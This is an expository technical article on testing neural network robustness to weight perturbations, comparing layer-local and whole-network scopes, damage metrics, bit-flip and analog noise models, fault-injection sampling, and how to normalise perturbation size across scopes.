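# Perturbing one layer or the whole network when testing neural network robustness

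## What a parameter perturbation test measures

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a line of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. A parameter perturbation test measures how much the network's performance depends on their exact values. The tester changes some or all of the parameters, runs the changed network on the same test data, and records how much worse it does.

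Researchers perturb a network's parameters mostly for practical reasons. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) mentions model compression, which rounds weights to save memory, and the study of why some trained networks do better than others on unseen data. It also mentions security, since an attacker who can flip bits in memory can corrupt a network without touching its inputs. Hardware engineers are interested because programming errors and drift make the stored weights slightly inaccurate in analog in-memory chips, which save energy by doing multiplications inside the memory array (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Autoregression*).

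The tester has to decide how much of the network to perturb at once. The two obvious choices are one layer and the whole network, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same network is robust.

### The network as a chain

Write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ = (θ1, …, θL) collects the parameters of its L layers. In the feedforward network that Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, take as their model, each layer l has one matrix of weights, W_l. The layer multiplies the numbers it receives by this matrix and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function φ:

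z_0 = x,  z_l = φ(W_l z_{l−1}),  f(x; θ) = W_L z_{L−1}

The intermediate values z_l are the activations. The last layer has no φ and produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Any layer l, with weights W_l, has some layers before it and some after it. If the tester changes only W_l, layer l receives the same activations as in the trained network and the later layers keep their trained weights, so the error starts at layer l. If earlier layers have changed too, layer l receives activations that are already wrong and adds an error of its own.

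Many real networks have skip connections, which carry a signal around several weight matrices and add it back in afterwards. Here, a module is one weight matrix or convolution with its bias, and a block is several modules joined by a skip connection. Researchers use "layer" for both, but altering a whole block is a larger intervention than altering one module inside it.

The test replaces θ by θ + δ, where δ = (δ1, …, δL) has one entry for every parameter. Its scope is the set S of layers in which δ may be non-zero in a single trial:

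δ_l = 0 for every layer l outside S

The test is layer-local when S = {l} and covers the whole network when S = {1, …, L}. Tsai and colleagues also use an index set with one layer and all layers as special cases. S can contain any number of layers in between. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Visual Conventions*, perturb an image generator to get less conventional pictures, with δ nonzero only in the attention matrices of five layers. A test aimed at the whole network may still leave some parts out. *Beyond Autoregression* adds noise to every linear layer that runs on the analog chip, but not to the embeddings (the table that turns words into vectors) or the final layer that scores the next word, because those two stay on digital hardware.

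### Measuring the damage

The most common measure is the loss of accuracy. If A(0) is the accuracy of the trained network and A(σ) its accuracy under a perturbation of strength σ, the damage is

D(σ) = A(0) − A(σ)

Subtracting a network's accuracy under noise from its clean accuracy matters when the tester compares two networks. Suppose one falls from 90% to 80% and another from 75% to 72%. The first is still more accurate under noise, but the second has lost less accuracy. Feng, Ye and colleagues distinguish accuracy under noise from accuracy lost because part of the gap between two noisy models may already exist between the clean ones.

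Accuracy changes only when a prediction changes, so testers often measure the loss instead. Training reduces the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. The relative increase in loss is (ℒ(σ) − ℒ(0)) / ℒ(0). For language models, a related measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). If the loss uses natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 multiplies perplexity by about 1.105, whatever the starting loss.

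A random change can also lower the loss. Averaging over many draws would let increases and decreases cancel, which could make a sensitive layer appear insensitive. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) avoids this by averaging the absolute change in loss, but this measure doesn't distinguish harm from improvement.

The margin gives a finer reading of a single input. For an input whose correct class is t, it is the score of that class minus the best score among the others:

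m(x; θ) = f_t(x; θ) − max over i ≠ t of f_i(x; θ)

A positive margin means a correct prediction, and the prediction changes when the margin falls below zero. With scores of 5.0, 3.8 and 1.2 for three classes, the first being correct, the margin is 5.0 − 3.8 = 1.2. If a perturbation moves the top two scores to 4.4 and 4.1, the margin falls to 0.3. The prediction is still correct, so accuracy has not changed, but the margin has shrunk by three quarters. For a language model, the margin can be calculated for each token, using log-probabilities instead of scores.

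Some tasks have no correct answer to compare the output with. *Breaking Visual Conventions* measures a layer's sensitivity by how much the generator's output changes, relative to its original size and to the strength of the noise. This works without labels, but a large change is not necessarily harmful.

### The kinds of change

Additive noise shifts every weight in the chosen layer or network by a random amount. An early example, *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), draws each shift from a Gaussian with mean zero and a spread proportional to that of the chosen layer's weights.

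Multiplicative noise multiplies each weight θ by a random factor 1 + σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian draw. Large weights therefore move more than small ones, and a weight of zero does not move. *Beyond Autoregression* covers both additive and multiplicative noise with one formula, in which each weight receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation k|θ| + b. The noise is purely multiplicative when b = 0, and it is additive with the same standard deviation for every weight when k = 0. At k = 0.1 and b = 0, a weight of 0.5 gets noise with standard deviation 0.05, and a weight of 0.01 gets noise with standard deviation 0.001.

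A bit flip changes one binary digit of a stored weight from 0 to 1 or back. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) represents this as an exclusive-or between the stored bits and a mask that has a 1 wherever a flip occurs. Each bit flips with a probability given by the bit-error rate. The size of the resulting δ depends heavily on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 adds about 0.00000006, flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5, and flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10^38.

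Re-initialisation returns a layer to the values it had before training. Re-randomisation replaces the layer's values with new random ones, drawn from the same distribution as the starting values. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) define both operations, keep all other layers at their trained values and evaluate the network without retraining it. These changes can be far larger than noise, and the tester does not choose their size. For re-initialisation, δ_l is the change that training made to the layer, with the sign reversed. The starting weights also determine what a reset removes. In the "block reversion" of *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026), a block returns to weights already learned from natural images, so the reset undoes only the later training on medical scans.

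In a worst-case test, the tester searches within a fixed limit for the δ that does the most damage. Tsai and colleagues repeatedly nudge every weight in the direction that raises the loss, then clip the result so that no weight ends up more than ε from its trained value. Random and worst-case tests measure different things, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks* (2020) describes networks that tolerate typical random changes but fail under particular small ones.

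### Changes to inputs and activations are a different test

"Robustness" in machine learning more often refers to inputs. For example, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add noise to the data and leave the network unchanged. Other work adds noise to the activations. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) does this at one chosen layer, so a reader can easily mistake its test for a layer-local parameter test.

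One line of algebra shows how weight noise and activation noise are related. If a layer receives z, then

(W_l + δ_l) z = W_l z + δ_l z

so a weight change reaches the layer's output as an added error δ_l z. The error grows with the activations coming in, and δ_l is the same for every input. Independent activation noise has neither property. Its errors tend to average out over a test set, whereas an unlucky δ_l stays unlucky for all ten thousand test images.

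Fault studies make the same distinction. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) separates weight faults, in the memory that holds learned parameters, from neuron faults, in the memory that holds intermediate outputs (activations), and injects new neuron faults for each input. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) note in *TreeFI* that the value an activation fault corrupts depends on the input, so the tester has to choose an input as well as a location, whereas one corrupted weight can be used for the whole test set.

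### Two meanings of "network-wise"

The term "network-wise" is confusing because two communities use it for very different tests. In work on noise and compression, it suggests changing every parameter at once, but in hardware reliability it usually describes where the faults are sampled from. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues run network-wise and layer-wise campaigns, and in both campaigns each trial corrupts only one bit of one weight. The network-wise campaign samples faults from the entire network, while the layer-wise campaign draws a separate sample for each layer.

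In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues test several networks, including ResNet-20, an image classifier listed with 268,346 weights. A whole-network noise trial alters all of these weights at once, while a network-wise fault trial alters only one. They define the network-wise failure rate as the share of faults, across the whole network, that lead to wrong predictions. A low rate means that a single random fault seldom causes a wrong prediction, but it does not show that the network would survive a small error in every weight.

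The name "one-at-a-time fault sampling" avoids the clash, so "whole-network perturbation" can keep its plain meaning of a simultaneous change. Fault models with a bit-error rate are closer to simultaneous perturbation, because every bit in scope can flip in the same trial. At an error rate of one in a million, a million 32-bit weights would have an average of 32 bits flipped at once.

Sampling faults from the whole network also shows little about which layer is weak. The tool in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) calculates each layer's share of the elements in the model. If faults are sampled in proportion to layer size, few land in a small layer. The first layer of ResNet-20, for example, holds 432 weights, or 0.16% of the total. Both Ruospo papers warn against drawing conclusions about layers or bits from a sample that treats the network as a black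 box.

### What each scope gives up

A single-layer test shows how fragile one layer is when the rest of the network is intact. Repeating the test for every layer ranks the layers by fragility. Evans and Tanner recommend using their single-layer result this way, to find the layers that compression is most likely to disrupt. A whole-network test measures how much perturbation the network as a whole can tolerate, which an engineer needs to know if the chip disturbs every weight. It does not identify where the network fails.

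The mathematics also differs between changing one layer and changing several. For one layer, Evans and Tanner derive an exact formula for the smallest weight change that produces a given output, provided that the later layers are locally invertible. Changes in several layers have no such closed form, so they use a bound that is less precise but holds for far more networks. Tsai and colleagues prove single-layer bounds that use the clean activations entering the altered layer, and all-layer bounds that have to use activations already disturbed by changes in earlier layers.

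A network with two weights is enough to show the trade-off. The input is 1. The first layer multiplies it by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 1.5, giving a score of 3 for "cat". The picture is of a cat and the score for "dog" is fixed at 2, so the margin is 1.

| Weights altered | First weight | Second weight | Cat score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| First only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
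| Second only | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.65 | −0.35 |

Both layers pass when tested separately, though the second looks slightly more fragile because perturbing it lowers the margin by 0.8, compared with 0.75 for the first. When both are perturbed together, the network labels the cat a dog. The margin then falls by 1.35, less than the 1.55 obtained by adding the separate falls. Zhang and colleagues found that in real networks, layers that tolerate being reset one at a time generally do not tolerate being reset together. An engineer also couldn't determine which weight to protect from the joint failure alone. In this example, restoring either weight corrects the label.

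## Choosing which parameters to perturb

The scope of a test should match the change the tester expects in the network. An engineer worried about stray bit flips needs to alter different weights from one who plans to run the network on an analog chip, even if both start with the same network and test data. A researcher who only wants to find the weakest layer needs to alter yet another set.

### What changes a network's parameters

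*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) simulates memory errors by flipping one bit of one weight per trial in language models made of 28 to 32 blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The flipped bit can be anywhere inside the blocks, but not in the embeddings or the output head (the final layer, which scores the next word). Many computers correct single-bit memory errors automatically, but Huang and colleagues use single flips because not all hardware has full error correction and because one bit is the smallest possible change.

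Bires and colleagues, who tested single-bit flips, acknowledge that real faults can also corrupt several bits at once. Lowering a chip's supply voltage, for example, raises the error rate throughout its memory. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) therefore flips many bits across the parameters in each trial, at a set bit-error rate. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flips bits the same way in the linear layers of OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. At its rate of 3 flips per 10,000 bits, about one weight in 400 is wrong. Most of the 500 trials left perplexity close to normal, but 26 pushed it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. This 5.2% failure rate is per damaged copy of the model, so it isn't comparable with a failure rate per flipped bit.

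Analog noise reaches every weight in the analog part of the chip, but the engineer chooses which weights go there, and that choice can greatly affect accuracy. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) tests two mixture-of-experts models, whose blocks contain many alternative feed-forward networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each word. Its noise model is fitted to measurements from a real chip, and even a weight of zero gets noise with a standard deviation of 1.4% of the largest weight in its column. One of the models, OLMoE, averages 63.17% on eight tasks without noise. At the highest noise level in the comparison, accuracy falls to 49.74% with the whole model on analog hardware, but only to 56.71% if the attention matrices and output head, which hold 5.37% of the parameters, stay digital.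 In the other model, DeepSeekMoE, noise in the output head alone (1.28% of parameters) does more damage than noise in all the sparse experts together (91.28%).

Quantisation rounds weights to fit in fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Both usually change many layers at once, but neither behaves like zero-mean noise. Rounding 0.26 to the nearest tenth gives 0.3 every time, and pruning always moves a weight towards zero. Errors like these can add up where random ones would partly cancel. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) compresses models by replacing each weight with one of a small set of shared values, then randomises those values while keeping their order. Randomising them in only two blocks raised perplexity more than 100,000-fold in all three models. Correcting the resulting shift in the scale of the weights delayed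 the collapse and made it much smaller. To find out whether a network will still work after compression, a tester should therefore apply the compression itself, since random noise of the same size could give a very different answer.

Compression often skips some layers or treats them differently. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes rounding all linear layers except the output head as typical. It also advises leaving out any gates that assign words to experts and any image or audio parts. An example in Red Hat's *LLM Compressor 0.8.0* (2025) stores attention matrices in 8 bits and feed-forward matrices in 4. The 8-bit scheme also rounds the activations, so perturbing only the weights would test only part of that change. Fine-tuning (further training on a new task) can also be limited to chosen layers, and the matching test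 perturbs those layers together.

Diagnosis aims to find where the network is fragile, not to model physical damage, so it makes sense to alter one part at a time even if no real fault would do so. *Weight Clustering* includes a test of this kind, which scrambles the weights of a single feed-forward matrix. Zhang and colleagues ran another, in which they reset one layer to its starting values.

### From question to scope

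The table matches each of these concerns with the scope that tests it.

| Question | Matching scope | What a result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does one memory error change a prediction? | One random bit per trial, drawn from all the weights in the exposed memory | An average failure rate per error | Tolerance of many errors, or of a small error in every weight |
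| Will the model work at a given bit-error rate? | Every bit in that memory, each with the same chance of flipping | How often, and how badly, the model fails at that rate | Which bit or layer caused a failure |
| Will the model work on this analog chip? | Every weight on the analog part, all at once | The expected loss for that chip and that division of the model | The loss if more of the model moves to the analog part |
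| Can the model be quantised or pruned? | Every matrix that the method changes, using the method itself | The loss from that method and its settings | The loss from random noise, or from another method |
| Can these five layers be compressed or fine-tuned? | Those five layers together | The loss from changing that set in that way | The loss from any other set, or how much each of the five contributes |
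| Where is the network fragile? | One part at a time, covering every part | A ranking of the parts for that kind and size of change | How much change the whole network can tolerate |

### What "all trainable parameters" leaves open

Two testers told to perturb "all trainable parameters" could alter different weights. For example, *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) reports a total of 1,362,626,560 parameters for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, with a set of added parameters. Subtracting the 126,812,160 added ones leaves 1,235,814,400 in the original model.

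*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the model's dimensions, which show where these parameters are. The embedding table holds a vector of 2,048 numbers for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, for a total of 262,668,288 parameters, or 21% of the model. The weight matrices in the 16 blocks hold another 973,078,528, or 79%. The remaining 67,584 are normalisation scales, which multiply the activations between the matrices. They make up only 0.005% of the model, but each one acts on every token. Llama has no biases in its blocks. If a model does have biases, the tester has to decide whether to include them, as Feng, Ye and colleagues do for the layers on their chip.

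Noise affects embeddings differently from the matrices inside the blocks. *MuonIO* (2026) explains that each token selects one vector from the embedding table, whereas a matrix inside a block usually receives an input with mostly non-zero numbers. Noise in a rare word's vector therefore has no effect on a test set that doesn't contain the word. The output head differs from both because noise there changes the output scores directly.

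Some models, including Llama-3.2-1B, have tied weights, meaning that the embedding table and the output head are the same matrix, so a tester can't perturb one without the other. Noise in a rare word's vector then matters even if the word never appears in the input, because the model uses the same vector to score that word as a possible next token. A script that goes through the modules by name may also add noise to the shared matrix twice by mistake. Two independent draws of equal size make the standard deviation of the noise 1.41 times what the tester intended.

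Advice about compressing output heads and embeddings is mixed. NVIDIA's *Skipping Layers From Quantization* includes both among the parts that often need full precision. But vLLM's *Quantizing the Input Embedding* reports that rounding only the embeddings of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to 4 bits barely raised perplexity, from 14.733 to 14.752. That result doesn't carry over to a tied model, where the same rounding would also affect the output head.

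Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, rescales activations using a running mean and variance collected during training. The network stores these statistics but does not learn them by gradient descent. PyTorch's *Buffer* documentation describes the running mean as part of the module's state but not a parameter. A script that adds noise to every parameter will therefore miss it, although a memory error could still corrupt it. Some testers recalculate these statistics after adding noise. *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization* (2020) does so by running data through the noisy network and measuring the new means and variances. This is a form of repair, so two tests that perturb the same parts of a network can give different results if only one includes it.

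### When only the adapters are trainable

Many people fine-tune a language model by freezing its weights and training small added matrices, called adapters. In the most common method, LoRA, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where W is frozen, B and A are the trainable matrices, r is their rank and α sets the scale of the update. For a d × k matrix W, this adds r(d + k) trainable parameters, as *How Low Can You Go* (2026) sets out. "All trainable parameters" may then mean only B and A.

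*Turbo Connection* (2026) gives 44,032r parameters per block for rank-r adapters on all seven matrices in each block of Llama-3.2-1B. At rank 8, the adapters in all 16 blocks have 44,032 × 8 × 16 = 5,636,096 parameters.

| Parameters altered | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and adapters | 1,241,450,496 | 100% |
| Original model only | 1,235,814,400 | 99.5% |
| Original matrices in the blocks | 973,078,528 | 78.4% |
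| Adapters only | 5,636,096 | 0.45% |

The first scope is 220 times as large as the last, but a tester could describe either as "all trainable parameters". The adapters may also cover only part of the network. Those in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) are attached only to attention matrices, so perturbing them would leave the feed-forward weights unchanged.

Testing only the adapters can make sense for finding out how precisely they need to be stored, but it would miss most of the problem on analog hardware. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) keep the pretrained weights fixed on analog arrays and train only the adapters, so hardware errors affect the frozen weights too. Adding the adapter update BA into the pretrained weights W before deployment leaves no separate adapters to perturb.

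One of the smaller variants in *How Low Can You Go* trains a short list of coefficients that every attention and feed-forward matrix shares. Changing one coefficient changes matrices throughout the network, so perturbing the trainable parameters cannot test a single layer in isolation.

### How finely to divide the network

A layer sweep also requires choosing whether to perturb one matrix, module or block at a time. This choice can change which parts look most fragile. In *HPD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added noise to Mamba, a language model that uses a running internal state instead of attention. The most fragile layer type by far was the output projection, which turns that state into an output, and the most fragile of the 24 blocks were the last few. The first result suggests protecting the output projection in every block, while the second suggests protecting every layer in the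 last few blocks.

They combined the two findings and corrected only the last output projection. This removed between 5.56% and 99.57% of the rise in perplexity, depending on the model and the noise. Where it removed little, either the correction was incomplete or much of the damage came from elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues found a similar split, although this part of their study corrupted activations instead of weights. On one reasoning task, the model Phi scored between 81.26% and 82.21% with errors in any of its first 29 blocks, and about 80% with errors in the last three. Within the last block, which they tested on a different task, the most fragile part was the matrix that narrows the feed-forward signal back to its normal width. Errors there cut Phi's accuracy from 84.00% to 76.78%. The comparison between blocks used only one type of matrix, so another type might have given a different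 ranking.

Larger units also contain more weights. A block of Llama-3.2-1B has 58 times as many matrix weights as its smallest matrix, so with the same noise per weight, a block can look more fragile because more weights have changed. A block can also fail even if every matrix in it passes when perturbed alone, like the two weights in the cat example. What counts as one matrix also varies between models. Phi stores three of its attention matrices as one, while DeepSeek and Gemma, the other two models in Huang and colleagues' study, keep them separate.

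### Reporting the scope

A reader can repeat a test only if the report identifies exactly which weights changed, so a count such as "ten layers" is not enough. Compression tools need an explicit rule for selecting weights, and a report can use the same kind of rule. Red Hat's example selects matrices by patterns in their names, and NVIDIA's selects everything and then lists exceptions. Names differ between models, and a pattern that matches nothing may go unnoticed, so the report should also give the number of parameters the rule selected.

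The report should also state:

- the exact version of the model, and whether adapters were present, separate or already merged
- what happened to biases, normalisation scales, embeddings and the output head, and whether any weights were tied
- whether batch-normalisation statistics changed, or the tester recalculated them
- which parameters changed together in one trial, and the unit used for a sweep

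Two sentences could describe which parameters were perturbed in a whole-network test of Llama-3.2-1B: "We added noise to all 112 weight matrices in the 16 blocks at once (973,078,528 parameters). The tied embedding and output matrix and the 33 normalisation vectors kept their trained values, and the model had no adapters."

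## Setting the size of the perturbation so that scopes can be compared

After choosing which weights to alter, the tester decides how far to move them. A layer has far fewer weights than the whole network, so "the same amount of noise" can mean several things, and the choice among them can reverse the ranking of the layers. The tester can give every weight the same noise, give every scope a perturbation of the same total length, or raise the noise in each scope until it does the same damage.

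### Equal noise per weight and equal total length

With equal noise per weight, every altered weight gets an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ, however many weights the scope has. This suits hardware in which every memory cell has the same level of error.

With equal total length, every scope gets the same norm budget. Evans and Tanner string all the weight changes into one long vector and take its length:

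‖δ‖ = √(δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_n²)

The same formula works for one matrix or the whole network.

Gaussian noise of size σ in n weights has an expected squared length of nσ², so its typical length is σ√n. The length varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. A typical length of r therefore corresponds to noise of size r/√n in each weight. The table applies both formulas to ResNet-20, using the layer sizes that Ruospo and colleagues list.

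| Scope | Weights | Typical length at σ = 0.01 | Noise per weight at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 432 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| One of the five largest layers | 36,864 | 1.92 | 0.0052 |
| Whole network | 268,346 | 5.18 | 0.0019 |

If every weight gets the same amount of noise, the whole-network perturbation is 25 times as long as the first-layer perturbation, so making the two equally long gives each first-layer weight 25 times as much noise when the tester perturbs that layer alone. In a whole-network trial of length 1, the part of the perturbation in the first layer has a length of about 0.04, so the network could pass and still fail when the first layer alone gets a perturbation of length 1. Giving each of the 20 layers a perturbation of length 1 at the same time would make the total length √20, or about 4.5.

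### A linear estimate of the damage

How much harm a perturbation does also depends on how steeply the margin changes with each weight. For small changes,

m(θ + δ) ≈ m(θ) + g·δ

where g is the gradient, a list of the margin's slopes with respect to the altered weights, and g·δ is the sum of each slope times the change in its weight. In the cat example, the slope is 1.5 for the first weight and 2 for the second. Lowering the weights by 0.5 and 0.4 should therefore lower the margin by 0.75 + 0.8 = 1.55. The true fall was 1.35, because the linear estimate leaves out the product of the two changes, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

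If the changes δ_i are independent random draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ, each term g_i δ_i has variance σ²g_i². The variances add up, so the change in the margin has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, and about half the draws raise the margin.

A worst-case perturbation of length r points directly against the gradient and lowers the margin by r‖g‖. Random noise of the same length typically changes the margin by only r‖g‖/√n, because most of the noise lies in directions that hardly affect it.

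Suppose a network has two layers. Layer A has 100 weights and a gradient norm of 3, and layer B has 10,000 weights and a gradient norm of 4. Squared gradient norms add, so the whole network has a gradient norm of √(9 + 16) = 5.

| Perturbation | Layer A | Layer B | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, σ = 0.01 per weight | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Random, total length 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
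| Worst case, total length 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The entries are typical changes in margin for random noise and decreases in margin for the worst case. At equal noise per weight, the whole network looks most fragile, followed by B and then A. At equal length, A looks more than seven times as fragile as B and six times as fragile as the whole network. The order in the worst-case test is the same as at equal noise per weight.

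In this approximation, the whole network never appears more robust than any of its layers at equal noise per weight, because including more layers in the perturbation can only increase the gradient norm. When the perturbations have equal length, the squared whole-network result is an average of the squared layer results, weighted by the number of weights in each layer. The whole-network result therefore lies between those of the most and least fragile layers. Here it is close to B's, because B has 99% of the weights.

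The linear estimate works best for small changes and a single input. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the linear terms cancel when the loss is averaged over many random draws. The remaining increase depends on the curvature of the loss and grows with σ². Doubling a small σ should therefore double the typical change in one input's margin but quadruple the average rise in loss.

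Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that at the end of training the gradients of different examples can cancel without any of them being zero. Opazo also compared the linear and quadratic terms in five trained image classifiers. The experiment shifted the activations entering the last layer in the direction that raised the loss fastest. At a shift of 0.1% of the activations' length, the linear term was typically 10.6 times as large as an upper estimate of the quadratic term. At 1%, the two were about equal. The experiment moved activations instead of weights, but it gives an idea of how quickly a linear estimate can become unreliable.

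For worst-case changes to one layer, Evans and Tanner's exact formula can replace the estimate when its conditions hold.

### Equal damage

A tester can also raise the noise in each scope until performance falls by a fixed amount, such as two points of accuracy, and report the noise level required. This avoids a common problem with using a single noise level, which may barely affect accuracy when applied to one layer but reduce it to chance when applied to another.

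In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng and colleagues use such a threshold, provisionally set at a 2% relative loss of quality, to compare language models on analog hardware. In the pair with 125 million parameters per model, a noise level of 0.15 raises the loss by 0.75% in the model that writes from left to right and by 0.19% in the diffusion model, which fills in a masked text over several rounds. These models reach the 2% limit at noise levels of 0.28 and 0.58, respectively. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the limits are 0.03 and 0.09, but Feng and colleagues judge those models by accuracy on maths problems. Because a 2% change in accuracy isn't equivalent to a 2% change in loss, these limits don't show that larger models are more fragile.

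When comparing networks, the tester should again measure the drop from clean accuracy, since the two 8-billion-parameter models start at 74.8% and 70.2%. All scopes of the same network start from the same accuracy.

Finding the distance at which the loss crosses a chosen threshold takes many evaluations. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) moved away from the trained weights in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. Each measurement took 50,000 passes over the data, or 100 per direction. Their trends also appeared with 50 directions, and other thresholds generally gave similar results. Some networks had exactly equal measurements, which Fan and colleagues attribute to overly coarse steps. A tester can save time by starting with large steps and using smaller ones near the threshold.

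Equal damage still leaves open how to express the noise. Suppose the threshold in the two-layer example is a typical margin change of 0.06:

| Scope | Noise per weight at the threshold | Total length at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| Layer B | 0.015 | 1.50 |
| Whole network | 0.012 | 1.21 |

Scope A is the most robust if perturbations are measured by noise per weight, but the least robust if they are measured by total length. The tester has to choose the measure that fits the question.

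### Rescaling weights without changing the function

All of these comparisons can also change even if the network's predictions stay the same. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. If we multiply one layer's weights and biases by c and divide the next layer's weights by c, the two changes cancel for every input.

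*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) challenges the idea that networks generalise better when small weight changes barely affect the loss. It shows that rescaling the weights can make the curvature of the loss arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. The same argument applies to noise tests.

In the cat example, with c = 10, the weights 2 and 1.5 become 20 and 0.15. The cat score is still 3 and the margin 1. The table shows the margin after subtracting 0.1 from one weight at a time.

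| Version | First weight | Second weight | Margin after changing the first | Margin after changing the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Rescaled | 20 | 0.15 | 0.985 | −1.00 |

The original network easily tolerates either change. The rescaled network appears almost insensitive to the change in the first weight but highly sensitive to the change in the second.

Dinh and colleagues also show that the gradient for the enlarged layer becomes c times smaller and the gradient for the reduced layer becomes c times larger. If a ReLU joins layers A and B in the two-layer example, c = 2 changes their gradient norms from 3 and 4 to 1.5 and 8, while c = 1/2 changes them to 6 and 2. At equal noise per weight, the tester could therefore make either layer look several times as fragile as the other by choosing c.

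Ordinary training settings can also create differences in scale. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained the same image classifier with batches of 128 and 8,192 images and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch network looked less sensitive when they trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but adding weight decay reversed the result. The small-batch network had the lower test error in both cases.

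Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the size of the weights. Small batches mean more updates, so weight decay shrinks the weights more times, and a fixed change is then larger relative to them. The classifier used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, so the size of the weights had little effect on what the network computed.

If hardware adds the same absolute noise to every weight, though, the rescaled network really is more fragile. An engineer can also use rescaling to make a network more robust. In the two-layer example, c = 0.87 gives both layers a gradient norm of 3.46 and lowers the whole-network norm from 5 to 4.90, a small gain because the layers were already nearly balanced. Setting c = 10 would raise the whole-network norm to 40. When a test uses absolute noise, rescaling is a problem for claims about what the network has learned, such as "the early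 layers are fragile".

### Scaling the noise to the weights

The simplest remedy is relative noise, such as the multiplicative noise θ(1 + σZ) that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations. In the linear approximation, the margin typically changes by

σ √(Σ (θ_i g_i)²)

Rescaling multiplies θ_i by c and divides g_i by c, or the reverse, so the product stays the same.

Suppose every weight in layer A has size 0.2 and every weight in layer B has size 0.05, and their gradient norms are 3 and 4. At σ = 0.1, the typical changes are 0.1 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.06 for A and 0.1 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.02 for B. For the whole network, the typical change is √(0.06² + 0.02²), or about 0.063. With c = 2, A's weights become 0.4 and its gradient norm becomes 1.5, so its typical change is still 0.06. B's typical change also stays at 0.02.

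Relative noise also helps make scopes comparable. Its typical length is σ times the length of the vector of weights in scope, so at σ = 0.1 a one-layer test and a whole-network test each move that vector by about 10% of its length.

A tester can instead set the noise in proportion to the spread of a layer's weights, as in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*. This works if the rescaling multiplies the whole layer by the same number. But a ReLU network can also be rescaled one neuron at a time, by multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) rules out layer-wide norms for this reason. For example, if a layer has two neurons, each with one incoming weight of 1, its norm is 1.41. Rescaling one neuron by 10 raises the norm to 10.05, so the other neuron gets about seven times as much noise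 even though its weight hasn't changed.

Li and colleagues scale the noise separately for each filter, meaning the set of weights that produces one output channel or neuron. They draw a random direction d and replace the part belonging to each filter j in layer i with

(d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) × ‖θ_ij‖

The tester scales each filter's perturbation to the same length as the filter, then multiplies the whole direction by a strength such as 0.1. With this correction, the differences between the small-batch and large-batch networks became much subtler, and the more sensitive networks now had higher test error.

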